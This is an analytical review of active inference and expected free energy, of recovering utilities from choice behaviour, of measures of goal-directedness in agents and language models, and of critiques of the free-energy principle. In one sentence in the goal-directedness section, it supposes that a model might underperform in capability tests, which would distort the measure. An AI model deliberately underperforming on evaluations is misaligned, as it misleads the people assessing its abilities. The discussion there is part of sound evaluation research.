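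Whether the agent chooses the best actions also depends on how it plans. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard scheme can guarantee the best actions only when the agent looks one step ahead. A later version called sophisticated inference, which works out what the agent would do after each possible observation, can guarantee them over any finite number of steps. The standard scheme is more limited because it compares fixed sequences of actions. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, give the example of a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. Suppose each is equally likely to be blocked, getting through is worth 1, and a longer safe route is worth 0.7. "Enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" are each worth 0.5, so a planner that considers only fixed sequences takes the long route. But "enter,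 then take whichever passage is open" is worth 1. Replanning after every observation doesn't help, because the agent never enters the short route.

The same limitation affects the T-maze example of van Oostrum and colleagues. Under the policy "visit the cue, then enter the left arm", the agent expects a reward only half the time, because its second move is fixed before it sees the cue. It still visits the cue for the information gain, and can then plan again using what it learned. Better planning, in which the second move depends on the cue, would lead the agent there without a bonus for information.

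Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, makes this idea precise for problems where the agent only partly observes the state. A Bayes-optimal policy assigns a value to each belief, taking into account that later observations will change the belief. It explores whenever exploring leads to more reward, without any added bonus for exploring. Friston and colleagues correctly object that no value function of states can produce this kind of information-seeking, but the Bayes-optimal value function is defined on beliefs.

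Wei then considers a naive planner that has the same rewards but plans as if it would learn nothing along the way. Following a 1966 theory by Ronald Howard, Wei defines the value of information as the difference between the expected rewards of the optimal and naive planners. An agent that minimises expected free energy predicts its future beliefs in the same way as the naive planner, but adds the information gain to its rewards. Wei derives a bound on how much reward this agent loses relative to the optimal one, and concludes that adding the information gain helps to reduce the loss caused by naive planning.

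On this interpretation, information gain is a rough estimate of how useful information will be, and the agent's goals are entirely in its expected log preference. The estimate can be poor, as with the clue that was right 70% of the time. Wei warns that the agent may be "distracted" from collecting rewards, and attributes this to the shape of the score. In ordinary problems of this type, the best achievable value is a convex function of the agent's beliefs, so being certain is on average at least as good as being unsure. Wei proves that the one-step reward implied by expected free energy is concave instead. For the sealed box, for example, −G is 0 when the agent is unsure of the contents, but averages −0.500 over boxes whose contents the agent already knows.

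Da Costa and colleagues report that active inference has often matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on tasks that involve collecting rewards, and has done particularly well in changing environments. These results support using it as a method, but they don't show that the score measures what an agent wants, since an agent may do better with an inaccurate estimate of the value of information than with none.

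### Matching or maximising?

Risk raises a different problem, because it is zero only if the observations follow the preferred distribution exactly. An agent that minimises risk therefore tries to see B 20% of the time, whereas an expected utility maximiser with U = log C never chooses B when it can have A. Gottwald and Braun class active inference under variational free energy, which measures deviation from a reference. Deviation in either direction is bad, so an agent is penalised for seeing A all the time as well as for seeing it only 60% of the time.

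A divergence summed day by day doesn't describe a wish for variety either, though matching can look sensible in that case. Suppose someone wants meat on four days out of five and fish on the other, and the preferred distribution is set to (0.8, 0.2) each day. A fixed rota with four days of meat and one of fish satisfies the wish perfectly, but its total risk is 4 × 0.223 + 1.609 = 2.502 nats, because every meal is known in advance. Drawing lots each day with these probabilities has zero risk, though about a third of all five-day periods would have no fish. A utility function over all five days could reward having exactly one fish day, whichever day it was.

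A preferred distribution may also be impossible to achieve. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) examine agents whose preferences over states and observations must be consistent. In their example, observation A occurs 60% of the time in one state and 40% of the time in the other. Any distribution over the two states therefore gives A a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and only preferences in that range are admissible. A preferred distribution of (0.8, 0.2) over observations would require state "probabilities" of 2 and −1.

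Utility functions have no such restriction. A person can value A over B by any amount, however rarely A occurs, and her expected utility is still well defined. Champion and colleagues stress that working programs avoid the problem by using preferences over states alone or over observations alone. The restriction applies when a theorist uses both, or moves between formulas that use different ones. Still, it shows that a distribution used as a goal must satisfy requirements that come from its being a distribution, not from what the agent wants.

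### Where does the information term come from?

Friston and his co-authors have argued for expected free energy from the premise that organisms minimise variational free energy. Such an organism should expect its future actions to minimise free energy too. Since it hasn't made its future observations yet, it has to average over them, and the result is supposed to be the expected free energy, G.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, deny the last step. Variational free energy compares the agent's belief after an observation with a model of states and observations. If we keep that belief and average over future observations, we get

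E[log q(s|o) − log p̃(o,s)],

where p̃ is a version of the agent's model biased towards what it prefers. Millidge and colleagues call this the free energy of the future. Expected free energy has q(s), the belief before the observation, where this formula has q(s|o). Replacing one by the other subtracts the information gain. So the term that makes the agent curious doesn't follow from extending free energy into the future. It comes from the replacement.

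They add that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on minus the expected log preference, so an agent that reduces it is guaranteed to limit how far its observations depart from its preferences. When the agent's inferences are accurate, G is a lower bound on the same quantity, so reducing it gives no such guarantee. For the box, G is 0 but minus the expected log preference is 0.500.

Millidge and colleagues also conclude that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because it can be written as the inaccuracy of the biased model plus the information gain. That conclusion depends on how the bias enters the model. The usual form of G assumes that p̃(o,s) equals C(o)q(s|o). The two logarithms of q(s|o) then cancel, and the free energy of the future is exactly −E[log C(o)]. The box has an inaccuracy of 0 and an information gain of 0.500, while the machine has an inaccuracy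 of 0.500 and no information gain. Their totals are equal, so the agent is indifferent to information rather than averse to it. Under this assumption, the most direct extension of free energy into the future is an ordinary expected utility with its sign reversed.

The paper's own proposal, the free energy of the expected future, is the KL divergence from the predicted joint distribution of states and observations to the preferred one. It retains the information gain, and it reduces to variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so one objective can be used for both perception and planning. With the same p̃ as before, it equals the risk alone. The three objectives rank the earlier options differently, and lower scores are again better.

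| Policy | Free energy of the future | Expected free energy | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Box | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The first column is expected utility, and the last is −J with β = 1. Millidge and colleagues say that their objective has a clearer foundation because it measures the difference between what the agent predicts and what it desires. But the objective makes pure noise attractive. Like expected utility, it depends only on the lottery over observations, but it violates independence and stochastic dominance, as J does.

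Champion and colleagues reach a similar view of the derivation by comparing four published formulas for expected free energy. Risk over observations plus ambiguity equals the negative of the sum of expected log preference and information gain, as shown above. The other two formulas use preferences over states. They equal each other and are never lower than the first two, provided the preferred distribution links states to observations in the same way as the agent's model. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston supports the formulas based on states with an argument that starts from an agent that reaches its preferred distribution. According to Champion and colleagues, only intuitive appeal supports the formulas based on observations.

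All four formulas agree when each state produces its own distinct observation. Champion and colleagues discuss a 2023 derivation by Friston and others that starts from the physics of systems with almost no random fluctuations, where this condition holds. The ambiguity term is then redundant, but Friston and his co-authors keep it in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. Without ambiguity, expected free energy is −J, and the information gain equals the entropy of the observations. The derivation therefore supports matching a preferred distribution in a world without noise, but it does not explain the different treatment of the box and the machine.

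### Planning as variational inference

Recent work instead changes the model so that ordinary variational inference produces expected free energy. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) multiply the agent's model by its preferred distribution and by three factors called epistemic priors. The first favours plans that lead to a wide variety of states, the second favours states in which observations are predictable, and the third favours observations that are informative about unknown features of the environment. They prove that the variational free energy of this enlarged model equals the average G of the agent's plans, plus a constant and a complexity term that penalises departures from the original model.

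The result makes variational inference algorithms available for planning, but it does less to explain why an agent should value information. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior is fixed before the inference begins. The epistemic priors, however, contain entropies and divergences of q, the distribution that the inference is meant to find, and Nuijten and colleagues choose them so that G will appear. Millidge and colleagues asked where the information gain comes from, and the same question applies to these priors.

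The experiments compare an agent that has the epistemic priors with two that lack them. One of these uses only its model and its preferences. The other adds a correction that stops it from planning as if chance events would go its way. The experiments use three environments. The first is a T-maze. The second is a "Reactivity Maze", in which a cue shows which of two goals is correct, but visiting the cue sends the agent to a random place, so it has to adapt its next move. The third is DoorKey, a grid world where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. Nuijten and colleagues also ran two existing methods in the two mazes.

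| Method | T-maze success | Reactivity Maze success | DoorKey success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Preferences only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Preferences with correction | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | – |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 61% | – |

In the two mazes, the agents without epistemic priors never visited the cue. In the Reactivity Maze, the agent that used only its preferences always chose a safe option worth 0.33 over the correct goal, which was worth 1. In DoorKey, where the agent comes across the key and the door as it moves around, the epistemic priors made no difference to the success rate.

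Nuijten and colleagues conclude that epistemic priors are necessary for reliable information-seeking. This is true among the methods they tested, but they did not test a Bayes-optimal planner. In their T-maze, visiting the cue raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so a planner that anticipated its response to the cue would go there for the reward alone. The experiments show that an agent has to represent the usefulness of information somehow, but they leave open whether it has to value information for its own sake.

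Nuijten and de Vries separate the two requirements more clearly in a second study of the Reactivity Maze. They keep the epistemic priors but force the agent's future actions to be independent of the states it will reach. This agent has a reason to look for information but can't plan to use it, and it doesn't reach the goal reliably. Agents that can make contingent plans but have no epistemic term don't look for the cue. Sophisticated inference and the full version with epistemic priors both solve the maze, so the advantage of sophisticated inference doesn't depend on its particular method of searching future possibilities.

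### Do people choose this way?

In 2015 Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues, including Friston, tested whether people minimise surprise, meaning departures from a preferred distribution, or maximise value. The theories make different predictions because matching a preferred distribution gives an agent a reason to keep its outcomes varied. A model that included the entropy of the outcomes explained people's simple choices between two options better than utility maximisation alone. People showed the same attraction to entropy in a control task with no explicit utilities.

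The result is evidence against the simplest form of expected utility theory, but it supports J and expected free energy equally, since both reward varied outcomes when there is no ambiguity. It is also the opposite of what Bernheim and Sprenger's split-prize experiment found, where extra entropy lowered a gamble's value. People may like variety in some tasks and dislike complexity in others, in which case no entropy term with a fixed sign will describe their choices in both. Keeping options open is often useful in everyday life, so people could also do it out of habit in a laboratory task where it brings no benefit.

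A sharper test would offer people the same odds in two forms, as with the box and the machine. Expected utility and J both predict indifference. Expected free energy predicts that people will prefer the chance that reveals a hidden fact to the chance that is only noise. The experimenter would have to make sure that participants couldn't use the fact later, because a Bayesian would also want a fact that could improve a future choice.

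## Can a utility be recovered from behaviour that fits the formula?

Any set of choice frequencies fits the Boltzmann formula, provided every option has some chance. Take a distribution p and any positive β, and let

U(x) = (1/β) log p(x).

If U(x) is defined as log p(x)/β, then exp(βU(x)) equals p(x), which already sums to 1, so p is the Boltzmann distribution for U. This works as well for a loaded die's rolls as for a shopper's choices. Since any set of frequencies fits the formula, an observer learns nothing about preferences from finding that one set does. To learn something, the observer has to fix part of the formula beforehand, or change the circumstances and check whether the same U still fits.

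### Habit, temperature and utility

Suppose a system picks A 73% of the time and B 27%. If its behaviour follows p0(x) exp(βU(x)), then

log(p(A)/p(B)) = β(U(A) − U(B)) + log(p0(A)/p0(B)).

The left side, the log-odds of A, is 1. Any combination on the right that adds up to 1 fits the data, and the baseline p0 may be just a habit. The table lists five such combinations and the chance of A that each predicts if the stakes double.

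| Utility gap, U(A) − U(B) | β | Baseline chance of A | Chance of A now | Chance of A at double stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 0 | any | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| −1 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

A system can even prefer B and still pick A most of the time, if its habit is strong enough.

An experimenter can double the stakes without knowing U. At first, a fair coin determines whether the system gets what it picked or nothing changes. Then the experimenter removes the coin, and the system always gets what it picked. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so this doubles the expected-utility gap between the options. The rise in the log-odds equals the contribution of utility at the original stakes, and the rest of the original log-odds comes from habit. If the chance of A goes from 73% to 82%, for example,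 the log-odds go from 1 to 1.5, so utility and habit each contributed 0.5 to the original log-odds.

This calculation assumes that β and the baseline stay the same when the stakes change. Dean and Neligh's subjects responded less strongly to higher rewards than a constant β predicts. If the chance of A rose only to 80%, the calculated habit would account for 0.61 of the original log-odds, but a system with no habit would also reach 80% if its β fell by 31%. A third level of stakes provides a check, because with a constant β and a habit of that size, the chance of A should reach 90% at four times the original stakes.

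Behaviour depends only on the product of β and U, so changing the stakes cannot separate β from the scale of U. If one person picks A 73% of the time and another 88%, the second may care more or choose more consistently. Setting the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0 gives each person a definite β, but only by assuming that both care equally about the difference. Comparing one person's choices under different conditions requires weaker assumptions. If time pressure lowers her chance of picking A from 88% to 73%, her β has halved, provided that her utilities haven't changed and she has no habit favouring either option.

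Changing which action leads to which outcome also helps. Suppose the left button delivers A and the right button B, and the experimenter swaps them. A system that wants A should now press left 27% of the time, while one with a habit of pressing left should continue at 73%. Psychologists define goal-directed behaviour similarly, as Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. Goal-directed behaviour depends on the value of its outcomes, whereas habitual behaviour is relatively insensitive to it. But a system that wants A and hasn't noticed the swap also keeps pressing left, so the experimenter has to know what the system believes.

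### One utility for every menu

With three options, a single menu gives two independent frequencies, and the formula has two utility differences that can be adjusted to fit them. Adding the three two-option menus raises the number of independent frequencies to five, but there are still only two utility differences. If the system picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula implies that it picks A over C 88% of the time and, when offered all three, picks A, B and C with probabilities 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Setting U to the logarithm of the observed frequencies no longer guarantees a fit, because the same U has to work for every menu.

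These predictions follow from Luce's axiom about constant ratios, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives and which differs from the independence axiom for lotteries. Choices among duplicate options, such as the two buses discussed earlier, violate it. Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus the other half. After the company adds an identical blue bus, she still takes the train half the time and divides her other trips evenly between the buses. To fit those frequencies, a modeller has to lower the utility of the red bus by 0.693/β, although the red bus hasn't changed. If U may change with the menu, any frequencies fit again.

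The commuter's behaviour is evidence against logit choice but not against stable preferences, since she may first choose between train and bus and only then pick a bus by colour. Passing the menu test doesn't show that a system has preferences, because a system that gives each option a fixed habitual weight and rescales the weights to fit the menu satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives exactly. Varying the menu therefore tests whether the formula fits, but the stakes must also be varied to tell how much of the formula reflects utility.

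### Beliefs and losses

Choices under uncertainty depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, developed in the 1940s, connects the two. It concerns a decision-maker who knows her loss from each action in each possible state of the world, but not which state is actual. A decision procedure specifies an action, possibly a random one, for each observation she might make. It is admissible if no other procedure does at least as well in every state and better in some state. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) states that if there are finitely many states and losses are finite, every admissible procedure minimises expected loss under some prior. Conversely, if a prior gives every state a positive probability, any procedure that minimises expected loss under it is admissible.

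Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella, with these losses:

| Action | Loss if dry | Loss if it rains |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 5 |
| Take a broken umbrella | 2 | 6 |

We can plot each action as a point, with its loss in dry weather on one axis and its loss in rain on the other. Random choices between actions fill the area between the points. The admissible choices lie on the lower left edge, where reducing one loss means increasing the other. Here the edge is the line from (0, 5) to (1, 1). Its slope corresponds to a 20% chance of rain, at which taking the umbrella and leaving it at home both have an expected loss of 1. Tossing a coin between them is therefore optimal under that prior, but so is taking the umbrella 73% of the time, or always. A prior makes random choice optimal only by making the decision-maker indifferent, and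 then we can learn nothing about her preferences from how often she chooses each action.

Active inference researchers use the theorem to exchange preferences for beliefs. In *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) restrict it to admissible behaviour and note that more than one combination of prior and cost function can produce the same decisions. Others drop the restriction. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), for example, claims that for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior makes the behaviour optimal. This is false for carrying the broken umbrella, which is worse than leaving it at home in both kinds of weather and so isn't optimal under any prior. If the losses can vary too, every behaviour is optimal for some combination of prior and losses, but only because any behaviour is optimal when a person loses the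 same amount whatever she does.

Even when behaviour is admissible, the theorem does not determine a unique prior and loss. Expected loss depends on them only through their product, so if we multiply the probability of a state by some factor, divide all the losses in that state by the same factor, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, the choices stay the same. Someone who thinks rain has a 30% chance, and for whom being caught without an umbrella is four times as bad as carrying one needlessly, takes the umbrella. So does someone who thinks rain has a 63% chance and finds the two equally bad. A forecast changes the odds of rain by the same factor for both, so they also respond identically to every forecast. To tell them apart, we could offer each a prize unrelated to getting wet and ask whether they would rather win it if it rains or if they draw a red ball from an urn with 45% red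 balls. If the prize is worth the same to them in either weather, the person who thinks rain has a 30% chance should choose the urn, and the other should choose rain.

The ambiguity matters in psychiatry, where *Computational psychiatry* proposes using the theorem to characterise each patient by her prior beliefs. It acknowledges the worry that this permits "just so" stories about choices. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* likewise suggests that pathological behaviour makes sense once we know the belief behind it. But a patient who never leaves the house may overestimate the chance of an accident, or she may estimate the chance correctly and dread an accident more than other people do. Staying at home fits both accounts, and correcting her estimate would help only in the first case.

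The theorem also has limits when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a scientist estimates an unknown quantity from one reading with normally distributed error, and her loss is the square of her error. Reporting the reading itself is admissible, but it would be optimal only under a uniform prior over the whole number line, and no such probability distribution exists. Duanmu and Roy explain that admissible procedures in such problems are often only limits of Bayesian ones, and they recover an exact connection between the two by allowing infinitely small probabilities.

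### Preferences or mistakes?

People also fail to get what they want, so an observer has to separate their preferences from their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her biases. They suppose an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Any reward function is compatible with this knowledge, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

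A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program needs only a short addition, an instruction to run the planner on the reward, to produce the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd explanations are almost exactly that simple:

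- The person wants nothing and just behaves as she does.
- She is perfectly rational, and at every moment she wants to do precisely what she is doing.
- She is perfectly irrational, and at every moment she wants to do anything else.

We can't use simplicity to determine the direction of her preferences either. Any sensible account of what she wants has a counterpart that reverses both the reward and the planner and takes only a few more symbols to describe. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry. Changing the signs of both β and U leaves their product unchanged, so the predictions are identical for all stakes and menus. Taking β to be positive assumes that agents tend to choose what they like.

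The part of the argument about absurd explanations is close to a proof, but it depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible account. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring that operations such as reversing a reward have short programs. Their further claim that a sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which they support by pointing to the amount of detail in human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to state by how much.

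Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as approximately rational, because people often agree about each other's mistakes. If a chess player overlooks a checkmate, for instance, we assume she wanted to win and made an error. The observer needs some assumption of this kind before the choices can reveal a preference, but Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that nobody can know what other people want.

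### What a fixed planner allows

Assuming that the agent follows the Boltzmann formula is one way to fix the planner. Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from actions, has worked out how much this assumption allows an observer to recover. Suppose an agent moves between states s, chooses actions a with probabilities π(a|s), and maximises its total reward plus the entropy of its choices divided by β. Each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. The rewards that explain its behaviour are

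r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and v can be any function of the state. When v is zero everywhere, the reward is just the logarithm of the choice probabilities, as in the triviality result. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a single agent's behaviour therefore leaves one free number for each state.

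Observing the agent in other conditions removes much of this freedom. Suppose β is 1 and an agent turns left 73% of the time. Turning left may earn it 1 more unit of reward immediately, or 2 more units one step later, which are worth 1 now if γ is 0.5. If γ rises to 0.9, perhaps because the task has become less likely to end early, the agent should still turn left 73% of the time in the first case, but 86% of the time in the second. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. The proof assumes the weight on entropy is known, so the scale of the inferred reward still depends on β. An observer also still can't tell a reward for turning left from a habit of turning left unless the stakes change.

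Restricting what a utility may depend on also makes it testable. Friston, Adams and Montague point out that a value function of states can't account for the rotational part of movements such as walking and writing. Someone who always moves to a position of higher value can never return to where she started, so seeing her walk in a circle would refute the hypothesis that she moves this way. If the utility could depend on her whole path, we could find one to fit any walk.

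### Measuring how well a utility predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, combine several of these ideas in a measure they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. The measure takes a proposed utility function U and works out how an agent pursuing U would behave at each level of competence. For each expected utility that the agent could achieve, the model of its behaviour is the policy with the most entropy, which in a single decision is a Boltzmann policy with some β. MEG is the average log-probability that the best of these policies gives to the system's actual choices, minus what random guessing would give:

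MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(chosen action)] − log(1/n),

where n is the number of actions. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each with probability one half, and moves one way. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its moves have an average log-probability of −0.50 under the best-fitting policy, against −0.69 for guessing, so its MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions. Doubling U changes neither score, because the best-fitting β halves. This is an advantage over fixing β at 1, where doubling U would make the second mouse look more goal-directed.

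Varying the cheese's position helps distinguish a mouse that is pursuing cheese from one that is following a habit. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right, and a mouse turns left 80% of the time regardless. It gets the cheese half the time, as it would by moving at random, so its MEG for cheese is 0. If the cheese were always on the left, the same behaviour would have an MEG of 0.19.

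The choice of variables matters for the same reason. For a utility that rewards turning left, the habitual mouse scores 0.19 even when the cheese moves. MacDermott and colleagues note that if utility may depend on a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They therefore let the user define utilities over other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. When U is unknown, MEG is the highest score across all utility functions in the chosen class.

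In their experiments, an agent had to cross a grid beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. As the experimenters replaced more of its best moves with random ones, its MEG fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best utility that a neural network could find. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. MEG for the true reward fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it, but MEG for the best utility stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the reward it was maximising. The utility that best predicts behaviour in one environment can therefore differ from the one the agent is maximising. Starting the agent near a different part of the goal would help to expose the error.

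MEG also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest multiplying the score by −1 when a system does worse than chance, which restores the assumption that agents pursue what they like. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence a set of variables provides about a system's goals, and warn that a low score doesn't show that the system has none.

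### Ability and willingness

Everitt and colleagues object that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse goal-directedness with ability. A clumsy agent that tries hard and a skilled one that hardly tries may perform equally well, and the formula would give both the same low β. Their own measure compares an agent with what it could achieve:

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

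Everitt and colleagues tested language models on building towers from three to five simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, the model would average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it could, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. It then scores 0.75, because it gained 1.5 of the possible 2 cm. To estimate a model's ability, the researchers had it measure single blocks separately, then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. Most of the models, tested in spring 2025, scored below 1. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

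This measure needs a stated goal, so it tests whether a system pursues that goal but doesn't discover what goals the system has. It also assumes that the system performs as well as it can in the separate tasks. If a model underperformed equally in those tasks, the measure would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. This assumption plays the same role as fixing the planner in inverse reinforcement learning.

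*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead compares agents' moves in a grid directly with the best moves. Accuracy fell as grids became larger and obstacles denser, while distance from the goal affected accuracy only in larger grids. An agent that cared equally about every goal but found large grids harder would produce this pattern, so the decline doesn't show a weaker preference.

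Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can identify a goal. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Each of these goals would lead it along the same path through a maze with one piece of cheese. Offering bread as well or feeding the mouse beforehand can separate them, but each test leaves finer distinctions open, such as whether the mouse would accept a different cheese tomorrow. They also consider a maze without cheese, where every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, and object that all behaviour is then equally goal-directed. MEG is 0 for every mouse in that maze, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence, since nothing a mouse does there could show whether it wants cheese.

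## Do these models explain agency or redescribe it?

The measures of goal-directedness compare a system's behaviour with a goal that somebody proposes, and a system can score zero. Friston's free-energy principle is far more general, holding that anything that persists and stays distinct from its surroundings will behave as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations and acting to bring about what it predicts. On this view, anything that persists in this way has something like beliefs and purposes. Some critics object that the principle is false of many real systems, while others object that it is so general that no system could violate it.

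### From persistence to inference

Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, starts the argument with a system under continual random disturbance that has settled into a steady pattern, so that each of its states has a fixed long-run probability. The surprisal of a state is minus the logarithm of that probability.

Suppose a person's temperature follows a normal distribution around 37 °C with a variance of 0.1, and that at 38 °C it falls by 0.5 °C per hour on average. The slope of surprisal at 38 °C is 10 nats per degree. Multiplying this slope by 0.05, which measures the strength of the disturbances, gives the rate of 0.5 °C per hour. The same multiplication gives the right rate at every temperature, so on average the temperature moves toward lower surprisal at a rate proportional to the slope. A system with several variables can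 also circulate among equally probable states, as the hands of a clock do.

So far, the system only tends to return to the states it is usually in, as a marble in a shaking bowl does. Andrews (2021) remarks in *The math is not the territory* that such a system prefers its probable states in the way that a ball likes to roll downhill.

The theorist introduces inference by dividing the variables into internal states, external states and a Markov blanket between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the external states affect, and active states, through which the internal states affect the external ones. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the external states from the internal ones.

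Suppose the wall of a heated hut is the blanket. When the wall is at 10 °C, the inside averages 15 °C and the outside 5 °C, and both averages rise by one degree for each degree the wall warms. An inside average of 16 °C then corresponds to an outside average of 6 °C, so one could estimate the outside temperature from the inside temperature. The theorist then lets each internal state represent a probability distribution over external states. If that distribution is roughly normal, the decrease in surprisal becomes a decrease in variational free energy. Changes in the internal states count as perception, and changes in the active states count as action.

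By this reasoning, a hut that met the conditions would be estimating the weather. "Estimating" here describes a correlation between the two sides of the wall. The derivation doesn't address whether a cell or a person does anything more than this.

### Does the derivation hold?

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) gives counterexamples to the principle's central lemma as originally stated, and shows that different papers defined the Markov blanket in ways that are not equivalent. One definition requires that the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, while another requires that they be statistically independent once we know the blanket's state.

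All heat between the inside and outside of the hut passes through the wall, but the inside and outside temperatures can still be correlated once we know the wall's temperature. In a simple linear model, each temperature drifts towards its own normal value, and the wall exchanges heat with the inside and outside, all at the same rate. If random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, the inside and outside temperatures are independent given the wall's. If the disturbances inside have twice the variance, a correlation of about −0.035 remains, whereas the lemma assumes none.

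Biehl and colleagues also showed that when the original lemma holds, the distribution the internal state represents equals the true conditional distribution of the external states. The lemma therefore doesn't describe a belief that starts out wrong and improves, which is what people usually mean by inference. In a 2021 reply, Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr treated the objections as observations about an early formulation. They also discussed what the argument requires of the circulating part of the motion and how exact inference differs from approximate inference.

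In a second critique, *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied simple linear systems and found that the conditions held only in a narrow range of cases, which required a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. Aguilera and colleagues also found that the argument confuses how the average state behaves with how systems behave on average. Over many occasions, the hut's inside may average 15 °C when the wall is at 10 °C, but on an evening after a warm day, the inside may still be at 18 °C. The theory attributes an accurate belief to the average state, and a particular hut, with its own history, is seldom in that state.

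Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that earlier papers had been ambiguous on this point and discussed the proposed correction. They disputed the critique's treatment of surprisal and free energy, particularly where each reaches its minimum.

Restrictions like these make the principle apply to fewer systems but could make it more informative. If only some persisting systems satisfied the conditions, we would learn something about a cell by finding that it did, though this would not distinguish it from a hut that also satisfied them.

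### Maps and territories

Even a sound derivation leaves open whether the inference belongs to the system or to the scientist's description of it. Markov blankets came from statistics. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl used the term for the variables in a model that, once known, make all the others irrelevant to predicting a given variable. Which variables form the blanket depends on what the modeller has included. If the modeller adds a chimney to the model of the hut, the wall alone no longer separates inside from outside.

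In a 2022 paper, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued that the literature on the free-energy principle switches between this use and another, in which the blanket is a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. They proposed calling the two "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets". A scientist who uses a Pearl blanket performs inference with a model, while an organism that infers what lies beyond its own boundary performs inference within a model. One may believe that organisms do this, but the success of the mathematics doesn't establish it. van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, similarly distinguishes the models scientists use from those organisms might use, and recommends treating the theory's models as scientific instruments.

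Andrews goes further, arguing that the free-energy principle is an "empty formalism" and that asking whether it is true is a category mistake. On this account, a scientific model has a structure, usually some equations, and a construal, which relates the structure to something in the world. In 1910 Alfred Lotka published equations for chemical reactions that sustain themselves. In the 1920s Vito Volterra used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish had flourished in the Adriatic while the First World War kept fishing boats in port. The equations describe chemicals or fish only under a construal. Andrews argues that the free-energy principle is likewise only a structure, so one can only ask whether a particular model built on it is true.

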